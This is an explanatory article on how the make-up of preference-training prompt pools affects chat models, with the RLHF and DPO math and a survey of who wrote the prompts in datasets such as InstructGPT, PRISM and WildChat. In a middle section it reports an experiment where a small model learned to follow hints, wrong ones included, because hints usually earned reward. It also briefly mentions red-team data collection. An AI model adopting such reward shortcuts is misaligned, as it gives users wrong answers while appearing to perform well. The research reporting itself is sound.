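# How the Mix of Prompts in Preference Data Shapes Language Model Behavior

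## What is a preference prompt pool, and how can its make-up change a model?

A chat model is a language model that developers have trained to answer requests, partly by using comparisons between answers. A rater, who may be a person or another model, reads two answers to the same request, or prompt, and picks the better one. Many thousands of these judgments then shape how the model answers all its users. The prompts can come from customer traffic, paid writers, public chat logs or other language models. The full set of prompts for which a developer generates and compares answers is the prompt pool.

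The prompt mix is the share of each language, task, topic and user group in that pool. Skew is the difference between this mix and the mix of requests the model is meant to serve. Some skew is hard to avoid because the usual method draws on a fixed set of prompts. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) points out that such a set can have narrow coverage and diverge from what people ask in practice.

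In theory, under ideal conditions, the shares of different kinds of prompts in the pool have no effect on the model that preference training produces. Any effect of a lopsided pool must therefore come from the ways real training falls short of those conditions.

### From raw text to a chat model

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, received the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a further-trained model from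 the Allen Institute for AI, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

Several steps lie between those two behaviors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that later work treats as standard, which was used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. About 40 contractors worked on the data, and the SFT set held roughly 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors.

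For each of 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking gives a set of pairwise comparisons (36 for nine answers). Ouyang and colleagues used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for answers that raters would prefer.

The last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the reinforcement learning itself. The model wrote an answer to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and the algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. RLHF therefore uses prompts twice, first to collect comparisons and then for reinforcement learning, and the two mixes can differ. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on prompts from OpenAI's customers and from the contractors, but its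 reinforcement learning used only customers' prompts.

A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO uses the prompts in only one training stage.

Training recipes have since added more stages. Lambert describes current recipes that train several specialist models and then distill them into one. Most now also include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a rater checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem. Each of these stages has its own prompts. Two of the experiments below use these newer methods rather than preference training itself, which limits how well their results apply to it.

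### The objective, prompt by prompt

The standard model of a rater's choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is a prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and r(x, y) is the reward, a number for how good answer y is for prompt x. The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one reward is higher by 1, that answer's chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training a reward model means finding the r that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

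Reinforcement learning then looks for the model that maximizes

E over x from D of [ E over y from π(· | x) of r(x, y) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x)) ]

E stands for an average. D is the distribution of training prompts, so D(x) is the share of prompt x in the pool. The policy π is the model under training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The reference policy π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over answers drawn from π. It measures how far the new answers have moved from the old ones. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, training could push the model toward strange answers that the reward model overrates.

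The outer average in the objective is a sum with one term per prompt: D(x₁) times a score for prompt x₁, plus D(x₂) times a score for prompt x₂, and so on. Each score depends only on how the model answers that prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states that its own family of objectives decomposes over prompts in this way. If the model has unlimited capacity, meaning it can choose its answers to each prompt without affecting its answers to any other, it maximizes the sum by maximizing each term separately. Multiplying a term by 0.95 or by 0.0005 changes the term's size but not which way of answering the prompt maximizes it.

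Finding the peak for one prompt takes a few lines, which *EXACT* (2026) gives in full. The probabilities π(y | x) must sum to one, so attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to that constraint, differentiate with respect to π(y | x) and set the result to zero:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) − β + λ = 0

Solving for π gives

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective for a single prompt is strictly concave, so this peak is the only one. In words, the best policy takes the old probability of each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If the old model gave two answers equal odds, the rewards differ by 0.5 and β is 0.1, then the new odds are e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1.

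That formula does not include D(x), so the odds are 148 to 1 whether the prompt makes up half the pool or one-millionth of it, as long as it appears at all.

The same holds one step earlier, when the reward model is fitted. If every prompt has unlimited comparisons and the reward model is free to score each prompt separately, the fitted rewards reproduce the raters' choices on every prompt. The result also applies to DPO. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to read r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x) and put it into the Bradley–Terry model. Since that model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, leaving a loss that compares π directly with the recorded choices.

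Even under ideal conditions, preference training exaggerates the majority preference among raters on a single prompt. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) considers raters who disagree about one prompt. If 80% prefer one answer and 20% the other, and β is 0.1, the best policy gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time, assuming the reference policy favored neither. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so exaggeration this strong is ordinary. It is easy to mistake for an effect of the prompt mix, but the formula does not exaggerate a majority of prompts in the pool this way.

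Statisticians call this general situation covariate shift, where inputs come in different proportions in training and in use but the right output for each input stays the same. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the textbook result that, with enough data, a correctly specified model (one flexible enough to contain the true relationship) reaches the best predictions without reweighting its examples. An over-constrained model may fit well only in some regions of the input, and then the proportions matter. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces this distinction to work by Shimodaira in 2000 and adds that misspecified models occur in practice.

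So a skewed prompt mix has to change the model through limited data, shared parameters or missing coverage. This can happen in four ways: rewards are noisy where there are few comparisons, habits learned on common prompts carry over to rare ones, compromises favor the most common prompts, and old behavior survives where there are no prompts.

### Noisy rewards where comparisons are few

Suppose a pool has 10,000 comparisons, 9,500 on prompts from a majority group and 500 from a minority, and the developer wants to estimate how often raters prefer a short answer to a long one for each group. When the true rate is near one half, the standard error of the estimate is the square root of 0.25/n, where n is the number of comparisons, or about 0.5 percentage points for the majority and 2.2 for the minority.

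An error of two points matters when preferences are close. Suppose raters in both groups truly prefer the short answer, by 52 to 48. The majority's sample will wrongly favor the long answer about once in 20,000 tries, and the minority's nearly one time in five. The exponential in the formula above then amplifies the estimated preference, whether or not it is correct. At β = 0.01, if the short answer's win rate is estimated at 48% instead of the true 52%, a model that starts out giving both answers equally often will end up giving the long one more than 99.9% of the time.

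More data fixes this, but slowly. If the minority's share stays at 5%, the pool has to grow to 190,000 comparisons before the minority has the 9,500 that the majority started with. Real reward models do better than this arithmetic suggests because they share information across similar prompts instead of estimating each group separately, but the dependence on the mix never fully disappears. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that plain fitting on the training data finds the best predictor for the new mix when the model is well specified, but the rate at which the error shrinks depends on the training mix, the new mix and the number of examples. A pool that contains little information about the parameters that matter in use will need more examples to reach the same accuracy.

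Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound for RLHF that distinguishes the prompts on which raters gave labels from the prompts the model will serve. They show that the reward model's training error can grow in use by a factor of up to C, which is at most the product of two parts, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in the model's answers. The prompt part is the square root of the sum, over prompts, of (share in use)² divided by (share in the labeled pool). If two groups of prompts split the labeled pool 95 to 5 but are equally common in use, the prompt part is about 2.3. If the smaller group had only 1% of the labels, it would be about 5. The bound is an upper limit, and the actual increase in error may be far lower, but these figures show how the limit rises as a group's share of the labels falls.

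An average score can hide these effects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model can have high accuracy on held-out comparisons and still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts. For example, if 5% of the prompts are the minority's, a reward model that agrees with raters 75% of the time on the majority's prompts and 50% of the time on the minority's still scores 73.75% overall. For that reason, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests each reward model on held-out comparisons from its own source and on comparisons from other sources with different prompts, without tuning it on examples from those other sources.

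### Habits carried over from common prompts

A real model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so an update made for one prompt changes the answers to others. This carry-over often helps. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could summarize code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, though such prompts were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Skew in the prompt pool would be a much smaller problem if carry-over always helped in this way.

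However, the model carries over to other prompts whatever behavior went along with reward on the prompts in the pool. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) express this as a formula in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Let s be an answer's score for some trait, such as agreement with the user, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that answer. If the trait score of each answer stays fixed, the step changes the average level of the trait by exactly the covariance of ω and s. The trait can therefore increase even if the reward isn't based on it, as long as training tends to favor answers that have the trait. The prompt mix helps determine whether it does.

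Soubki and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model. The model answered arithmetic questions with four options, and each prompt included a hint about which option another person had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Between runs, they varied the share of training prompts with a correct hint from 10% to 90% and kept the underlying problems the same. Each run had 100 updates, each on 16 new questions. They then gave the models 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The wrong hints had almost no influence on models from the 10% and 25% runs or from a run without hints.

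The jump between 25% and 50% makes sense, since with four options a random hint is right 25% of the time. Above that level, the hint is informative, and following it increases reward on average. In the 50% run, following the hint became the dominant habit even though it earned no reward on half the training prompts. A model that could do the arithmetic reliably would have had less to gain from the shortcut, so a larger model might well behave differently. The rewards also came from a correctness check rather than from raters. Still, the result clearly shows that, with the reward rule held fixed, the mix of prompts can determine which habit a model carries over to prompts where that habit does harm.

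In the same paper, Soubki and colleagues also tested the opposite case with a policy that was a table of 512 prompts, 16 possible answers to each, and a separate entry for every prompt-answer pair. Each update changed only the rows for the 64 sampled prompts, so training on them neither helped nor harmed the others. Language models fall somewhere between this table and a model in which a single parameter controls the answers to every prompt, but nobody can tell where from the training objective.

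### Compromises settled in favor of the majority

Now give the model less freedom than it needs. Imagine, as a second invented case, a model with one length setting for all its answers. On 95% of prompts the users want length 10, on the other 5% they want length 2, and the loss is the squared distance from the wanted length. Training picks the setting m that minimizes

0.95 · (m − 10)² + 0.05 · (m − 2)²

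Squared error is lowest at the weighted average, m = 9.6. The majority's error is then 0.4² = 0.16 and the minority's is 7.6² = 57.76, which is 361 times as large. This gap comes from the groups' shares, since no comparison was noisy and every rater had an equal say. With an even split, the setting would be 6 and both errors would be 16. Under absolute error, the best setting moves even further from the minority, to the majority's 10, and the minority's preference has no effect on it.

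A second setting, or any other capacity to treat the two kinds of prompt differently, reduces both errors to zero. More data doesn't help, because ten million comparisons with the same share of each kind of prompt would give 9.6 again.

How often a large chat model has to compromise between prompts in this way is debatable. It can easily tell a request for a poem from a request for a bug fix, and it has billions of parameters with which to answer them differently. Compromises seem more likely when the two kinds of prompt look alike (two users type the same words but want different things), when the reward model is small, or when the training run is short. A short run may end before the model has learned the best answer to a rare prompt.

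Fixing a failure on rare prompts also improves the objective very little. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) includes a lemma showing that, when there is one hard prompt among many easy ones, the loss from doing badly on the hard prompt is multiplied by that prompt's share of the pool in the overall objective. If a kind of request makes up 0.1% of the pool, total failure on it reduces the objective by a thousandth as much as total failure on every prompt would. A developer who watches only the overall reward could easily miss this failure.

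### Old behavior where prompts are absent

When a prompt's share falls to zero, its term drops out of the sum, and every way of answering it scores the same. The KL penalty for that prompt drops out too, because the penalty also averages over prompts from D. The penalty therefore holds the model near its old behavior only on prompts that come up in training, not everywhere, as people sometimes think.

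The theory gives no useful guarantee in that region. The bound from Tang and colleagues requires the labeled prompts to cover the prompts in use, and its factor C goes to infinity as a group's labeled share goes to zero. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) extends its guarantee to new prompt distributions, but it also requires the training prompts to cover the new ones well.

A model's behavior on prompts missing from the preference pool therefore depends on the model it started from and on what carries over from training on other prompts. If the policy were a table that stored each prompt's answers separately, it would keep the reference policy's answers for the missing prompts. For a language model, the reference is the SFT model, so a kind of request missing only from the preference pool should still get roughly SFT-style answers. If the SFT data lacked it too, the model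 falls back on pretraining and tends to run on like a base model.

The closest thing to a direct test again comes from reinforcement learning without raters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) trained models on random rewards, which carry no information about quality, and varied the prompts. Performance fell mainly on the kinds of task the prompts covered. After 400 steps of training on 100 mathematics prompts, the SFT version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had dropped from 86% to about 32% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its general knowledge score fell only from about 65% to 62%, and its score for following instructions from about 79% to 77%. When the training used 10,000 prompts of mixed kinds instead, all three scores collapsed together.

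Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already strong in mathematics, with the same kind of random reward on 100 mathematics prompts raised its scores on two mathematics benchmarks. Training it on 10,000 prompts from a public chat log instead produced almost no gain on one benchmark and a loss on the other. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mix, because the two pools differ in size as well as breadth and repeating 100 prompts many times is an unusual way to train. But it suggests that abilities outside the sampled prompts can survive training nearly intact. Lambert also reports that the reinforcement-learning stage of Tülu 3 used only mathematics prompts, and the model kept its abilities across a broad set of other tasks.

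If a task is missing from the prompt pool, the separation that protects it from bad training can also keep it from benefiting from good training. If bad training on mathematics doesn't affect instruction-following, good training on short chats may not affect, for example, long tasks with tools. But InstructGPT's success with rare languages and code suggests that improvements can carry over to absent tasks. How much they do for any given task has to be tested by experiment.

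### Grades of evidence

The four routes call for different remedies, which helps researchers tell them apart. Noise shrinks as more comparisons are collected, even if each prompt type's share stays the same. A forced compromise persists until the model gains capacity or the shares change. A carried-over habit makes the model respond to minority prompts as it does to majority prompts, whereas plain absence leaves its behavior as it was before preference training. Few studies collect enough data to separate all four routes, and many don't change the prompts at all, so it matters what kind of evidence supports a claim.

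Ouyang and colleagues state that over 96% of their prompt data was in English. The data therefore overrepresents English relative to a worldwide public, but given the per-prompt solution, this does not show whether the model is worse as a result.

A correlation links a pool to a behavior across models or across groups of prompts. For example, models tuned on pools with more code might turn out to write better code. But developers who collect many coding prompts probably also pretrain on more code and hire raters who can read it, and any of these could produce the pattern.

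In a controlled experiment, the experimenter changes the prompt pool and keeps the rest of the training fixed. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) used one SFT model, built on Llama 3 8B, to generate two preference datasets, one from real prompts in the LMSYS chat log and one from synthetic prompts, then trained a model on each. On LMSYS prompts, the model trained on LMSYS prompts earned a higher average reward and won more comparisons. Pretraining can't explain the gap, since both runs started from the same model. The result shows that the source of the prompts matters, but not which feature of the mix is responsible, because the whole pool changed at once. A more precise experiment changes a single share, as Soubki and colleagues did with their hints, but their result comes from a tiny model, a toy task and a reward that involved no raters.

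## Who wrote the prompts behind the first preference datasets?

What the early prompt pools contained and lacked depended mostly on how their contributors were recruited. OpenAI used requests from customers it had admitted from a waitlist. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, paid American crowdworkers to chat with its models. OpenAssistant, an open-source project, relied on volunteers.

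### OpenAI's customers and contractors

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try out its models. Ouyang and colleagues did not use requests from customers who had built the models into working products, so the prompts reflect customers' experiments more than the public's use of those products.

Contractors sorted the customer prompts in the reward model's dataset by use:

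| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation (writing new text) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering (from general knowledge) | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering (from a supplied text) | 2.6% |
| Extracting information from a text | 1.9% |

Generation and brainstorming make up about 57% of the customers' prompts, and coding has no category of its own. Classification and question answering together account for only about 18%, whereas academic datasets of the time emphasized tasks that a program can score, such as classification. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two of these public collections, FLAN and T0, and compared both models with their own SFT model on prompts from customers outside the training data. Contractors preferred the FLAN model's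 answers 30% of the time and the T0 model's 27%. The mismatch in tasks probably explains part of this gap, but the models' training data also differed in the example answers, and the test prompts came from the same source as some of the SFT model's training data.

Customers wrote only part of the pool. OpenAI asked its contractors to write the first batch of prompts because customers had rarely typed instructions into the original GPT-3. It asked for three kinds of prompt: arbitrary but varied tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on the uses people had described in their waitlist applications.

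The balance between contractors' and customers' prompts changed from stage to stage. Contractors wrote 89% of the SFT prompts, partly because OpenAI turned each instruction that came with worked examples into several training prompts. Customers wrote 80% of the reward model's training prompts and all of the reinforcement learning prompts. Earlier training partly shaped even the customers' prompts, because customers had typed them into an earlier InstructGPT model. A customer who found that model bad at some task presumably stopped asking for it.

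Ouyang and colleagues tried to keep heavy users from dominating by removing prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and keeping at most 200 from any one user ID. The reward model's training set averaged about five prompts per user, but a user at the limit still counted 200 times as much as one who contributed a single prompt.

The figure of over 96% English comes from an automatic classifier that sometimes mistook English for another language, so the true share may have been 99% or more. If those shares held for the reward model's 33,000 training prompts, between 330 and 1,300 of them were in other languages. The classifier found at least 20 other languages in the data as a whole, so each had at most about 65 prompts on average.

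Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's customers do not represent all current or potential users of language models, let alone everyone the models affect. For most of the project, customers got access through a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group toward the company's "own networks." Customers may also want something different from what their own users want. A company might, for example, prefer a model that keeps people on its platform longer. The contractors who ranked the answers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They had to guess what a customer had meant without seeing where the answer would appear.

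InstructGPT sometimes accepted a false premise in a question and answered as if it were true. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" suggests that this may have happened because few training prompts contained false premises, but it does not test the idea by adding more.

### Paid writers and volunteers

The people who wrote the prompts for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset also chose between the answers, so they knew what each prompt was meant to ask. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recruited them through two sites for paid online work, Mechanical Turk and Upwork. On Mechanical Turk, they chose US-based workers with the site's "Masters" qualification. They also tried the site's international workforce. Spot checks suggested that the quality was lower, but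 they did not study this systematically.

At one point, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept the people whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They thought that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also be good judges of answers. Choosing raters this way also influenced which prompts were collected, because workers who asked plain, repetitive questions were less likely to be kept. About 30 selected workers then received the high-priority tasks. Of the 28 in this group who answered a survey, 82% were aged 25 to 44 and none was 55 or older. Among 115 other workers who answered, 82% were White.

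Workers on the helpfulness task could ask for anything a model could do in text, such as answering a question, editing a document or talking through a decision. Workers on the other task, called red teaming, tried to make the model say harmful things and then picked the more harmful of two answers. Partway through, Bai and colleagues sent their selected workers a list of ideas. Some resemble ordinary use, like pasting in a Wikipedia article and asking about it. Others only test the model, like asking why machine screws are important when cooking pasta. The researchers also discouraged repetition, which they suspect may have led experienced workers toward more esoteric conversations.

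The dataset has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-team comparisons, so red teaming makes up 27% of the total, compared with 49% in the first batch. These shares reflect how Anthropic assigned the work, so they don't measure how often people ask a chatbot for help with something harmful.

DeepMind trained its Sparrow chatbot on data from a similarly narrow group of people. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that all the participants lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and that 81% were White.

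*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website, open to anyone, where more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, replied to one another as the assistant, and ranked the replies. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Writing prompts was so popular that the site held a lottery to choose which ones would grow into full conversations. At release, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations were just an opening prompt still waiting in that lottery. The guidelines asked volunteers to write varied and challenging prompts, which again differs from asking them what they needed that day.

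English and Spanish dominated, and together with Russian, French and Italian they made up over 83% of the messages. English was common because the project started in the English-speaking open-source community, and Spanish was common because prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicized the project. The language shares therefore depended partly on who promoted the site, and bore little relation to how many people speak each language or use chatbots in it.

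Kilcher and colleagues posted a survey on the project's Discord server and received 270 answers. Of the respondents, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. Education and familiarity with AI varied much more. About 2% of the volunteers responded, and active members were more likely to see the survey, so the true share of men could be somewhat different. But active members also wrote more, and a small number of users contributed a large part of the dataset, so the survey is a better guide to who wrote the prompts than to the membership as a whole.

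### Do different people ask different things?

A pool of prompts written mainly by young men or by Americans is skewed only if other people would have asked for different things. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected data that can be used to test this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a paid research site. In the United States and the United Kingdom, they matched their samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to keep the most active countries from dominating the sample.

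Of these participants, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale. Each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two about something important to them or their values, and two about something controversial in their community, culture or country.

Kirk and colleagues turned each opening prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped prompts with similar numbers. This produced 22 topics covering about 70% of the prompts; the rest were too scattered to group. For each topic, they fitted a regression that used the writer's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, and the type of conversation, to predict whether a prompt belonged to that topic. A coefficient is the change in the probability of choosing the topic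 when, for example, the writer is a woman instead of a man and everything else in the model stays the same.

With the type of conversation held fixed, 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 99% level. Chance alone would make about 1% significant, so the writers' identities mattered. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, Black participants asked less about climate change than White participants, and people from every other region asked less about abortion than Americans. The 11% figure doesn't measure how large these differences were. Even a small difference can be significant in a sample this large, though the test can still miss large differences in groups with few members.

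The instructions had a more consistent effect. The type of conversation was significantly related to all of the 22 topics except climate change. Participants leaned toward recipes, travel and popular culture when they could ask about anything, and toward abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict when asked for controversial topics. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold all three types of conversation, so differences between people can't easily explain this shift.

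In a second analysis, Kirk and colleagues looked for prompts that were nearly identical in meaning, such as different people's versions of "Does God exist?" They found 273 clusters, and in 84% of them the writers were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw from the participants, within the margin of error. They conclude that people from different backgrounds write about many of the same things. That seems right for the big subjects, though the 84% figure overstates the evidence. The clusters average 3.8 prompts, so together they contain about 1,030 prompts, or 13% of the total. With so few writers in a typical cluster, it is hard to tell a mildly one-sided group from a random one.

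The exceptions show what a convenience sample, made up of whoever is easiest to recruit, is likely to miss. Questions about treaties with Indigenous peoples came from Australia and New Zealand, and questions about Mexican, Argentine and Chilean politics came from Latin America. White participants in the UK asked about Scottish independence. Prompts written only by Americans would still include plenty about religion and war, but might include almost nothing about these local matters. A model trained on those prompts would have to handle such requests using what it learned from other topics.

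PRISM also has large gaps. Americans and Britons make up 42% of the participants, partly because of the two census-matched samples. About 65% of participants are White and 59% have a university degree. Only 60 of the 1,500 come from Asia, and only 31 describe themselves as Muslim. Everyone had to be fluent in English, and about 99% of the text is in English. The dataset therefore can't show what people would ask in other languages, or what people who never do paid online tasks would ask.

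### Representative writers and representative requests

Calling a pool representative can mean that its writers resemble the model's users, or that its requests resemble what users ask for in practice. Let w(g) be the share of prompts written by people in group g, and let q(t | g) be the share of that group's prompts that concern task t. The share of task t in the whole pool is then

Σ w(g) · q(t | g), summed over all groups g.

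Careful recruitment corrects w(g). Instructions, payment and the setting change q(t | g), and no amount of careful recruitment corrects that.

For example, suppose that 10% of men's everyday requests and 20% of women's are about health. If men write 89% of the prompts, health makes up about 11% of the pool. With equal numbers of men and women, it rises to 15%. If the organizers then ask this balanced group to spend two of every three prompts on controversial subjects, and none of those prompts is about health, the share drops to 5%.

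PRISM's census-matched samples are a real example of this. Their members are close to the adult populations of two countries in age, ethnicity and gender, but their requests differ greatly from how those populations normally use chatbots. Kirk and colleagues did not aim for typical requests because they wanted subjects on which people disagree. Among the 84% of participants who had already used language models, the most commonly reported uses were research overviews (49%), professional work (37%), creative writing (31%) and programming help (27%). The study, however, required two-thirds of the planned conversations to be about values or controversy.

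InstructGPT's customer prompts, by contrast, are good evidence of what Playground customers wanted in that period, because people typed them for their own purposes, without anyone suggesting a subject. But these customers had come through a waitlist that began with OpenAI's staff, and reweighting their prompts by age or gender would not recover the requests of people who never had access. Anthropic's red-team prompts are a poor sample of both ordinary requests and ordinary users, because a small group of Americans wrote them on assignment.

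A developer can combine the two kinds of prompts, using real traffic to set each task's share and recruited writers to supply requests that the traffic lacks. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give each source.

### More countries, similar instructions

Recent datasets have changed most in who writes the prompts and in which language. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. The median participant held 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. Each country has a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

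Some conversations open with a preset prompt, which lets researchers compare different people's choices on the same request. At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 such prompts. Participants wrote the other opening prompts and all later turns. Zhang and colleagues included these prompts to cover real-world uses better.

However, Community Alignment's instructions steered participants toward values. According to *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset on values in different countries, they asked participants to talk about something that was important to them or represented their values, with work, religion, family and politics among the examples. PRISM used almost the same wording for its values conversations. So even though the countries and languages changed, one can't assume that the resulting topics are what people in Brazil or India ask a chatbot on an ordinary day. *PLURAL*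 treats this steering as an advantage and keeps only Community Alignment's self-written prompts for its comparisons, in order to have prompts that bring out value judgments. That leaves 53,988 rows of data for India and 32,648 for Brazil. PRISM, by contrast, has too few participants from most countries to train a version of a model for each one.

Other recent projects have recruited more people, but not from a wider range of countries. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), 23,404 Prolific participants compared 28 models. They were sampled by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, but only in the United Kingdom and the United States. *The AI Gap* (2025), a study of how socioeconomic status affects people's use of language technology, drew 93% of its 1,000 participants from the same two countries.

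Even well-chosen prompts and writers may teach a model little if the candidate answers are all alike. Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping PRISM's opening prompts and changing only the answers. In one version, a single Llama model wrote each answer independently. Another version used PRISM's original answers from 21 models. In the third, one Llama model wrote four answers at once after being told to make them represent diverse values. A GPT-4o judge then chose whichever answer better fitted a given value, such as tradition or self-expression, and the researchers trained models on its choices.

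Models fine-tuned on independently written answers, even answers from 21 different models, beat the originals at expressing the chosen value only about half the time, close to chance. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge picked the training answers and scored the results, so the win rates may not match how people would judge them. But the prompts were identical in every version, so the difference must come from the answers. A developer who recruits writers in more countries could therefore still see little change in the model if the candidate answers express the same few values.

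## What do people ask in the large open chat logs, and how typical is it?

Open chat logs are public collections of real conversations with chatbots. The people in them asked for things they wanted, or at least wanted to try, rather than following a dataset's instructions for writing prompts. Developers therefore often take prompts from these logs, as in the earlier experiment that compared real LMSYS prompts with synthetic ones.

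The two main logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each contain about a million conversations, but their contents are very different. Coding is the largest subject in LMSYS-Chat-1M but makes up about 7% of WildChat. WildChat's share of text in languages other than English is more than twice that of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Neither log closely matches what OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own users, and the two companies' figures also differ from each other.

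### Two free websites

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to two chatbots in exchange for the right to publish what they typed. They put the chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Visitors needed no account but had to agree twice to the collection and sharing of their data. The public release contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, collected between April 9, 2023 and May 1, 2024. GPT-3.5 handled about three-quarters of the conversations, partly because the GPT-4 service shut down from July to October 2023 for lack of money.

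*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations with 25 models, collected from 210,479 IP addresses between April and August 2023. They come from a website that offered a demonstration of Vicuna, an open chat model, and hosted Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models. This site was also free and required no registration, and users consented by accepting its terms of use. Almost half the conversations (490,712) were with a single model, Vicuna-13B, and only 7,304 were with GPT-4. Any follow-up question in the log is therefore likely to be a reaction to a fairly weak model's answer.

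Zheng and colleagues state that most of their visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Such people often ask questions to test a model rather than because they need the answer. The log may contain questions copied from MMLU and MT-Bench, two standard tests of language models.

Zhao and colleagues measured the languages in both logs, counting by turn (one user message and the reply to it):

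| Language | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| Chinese | 13.4% | 2.5% |
| Russian | 11.6% | 2.8% |
| French | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| German | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Other | 14.7% | 11.3% |

The published totals seem to contradict this table because they use different counting rules. Zheng and colleagues report 154 languages for LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao and colleagues report 68 for their own dataset and 65 for LMSYS-Chat-1M, but they count only languages that appear in more than 100 user prompts. The additional languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly have very few prompts, and some may be mistakes by the language detector.

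WildChat has so much Chinese and Russian text because about 16% of its users' IP addresses were in Russia, 10% in mainland China and 5% in Hong Kong. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in any of these places, so WildChat's free website, which required no account, was a convenient way to reach OpenAI's models.

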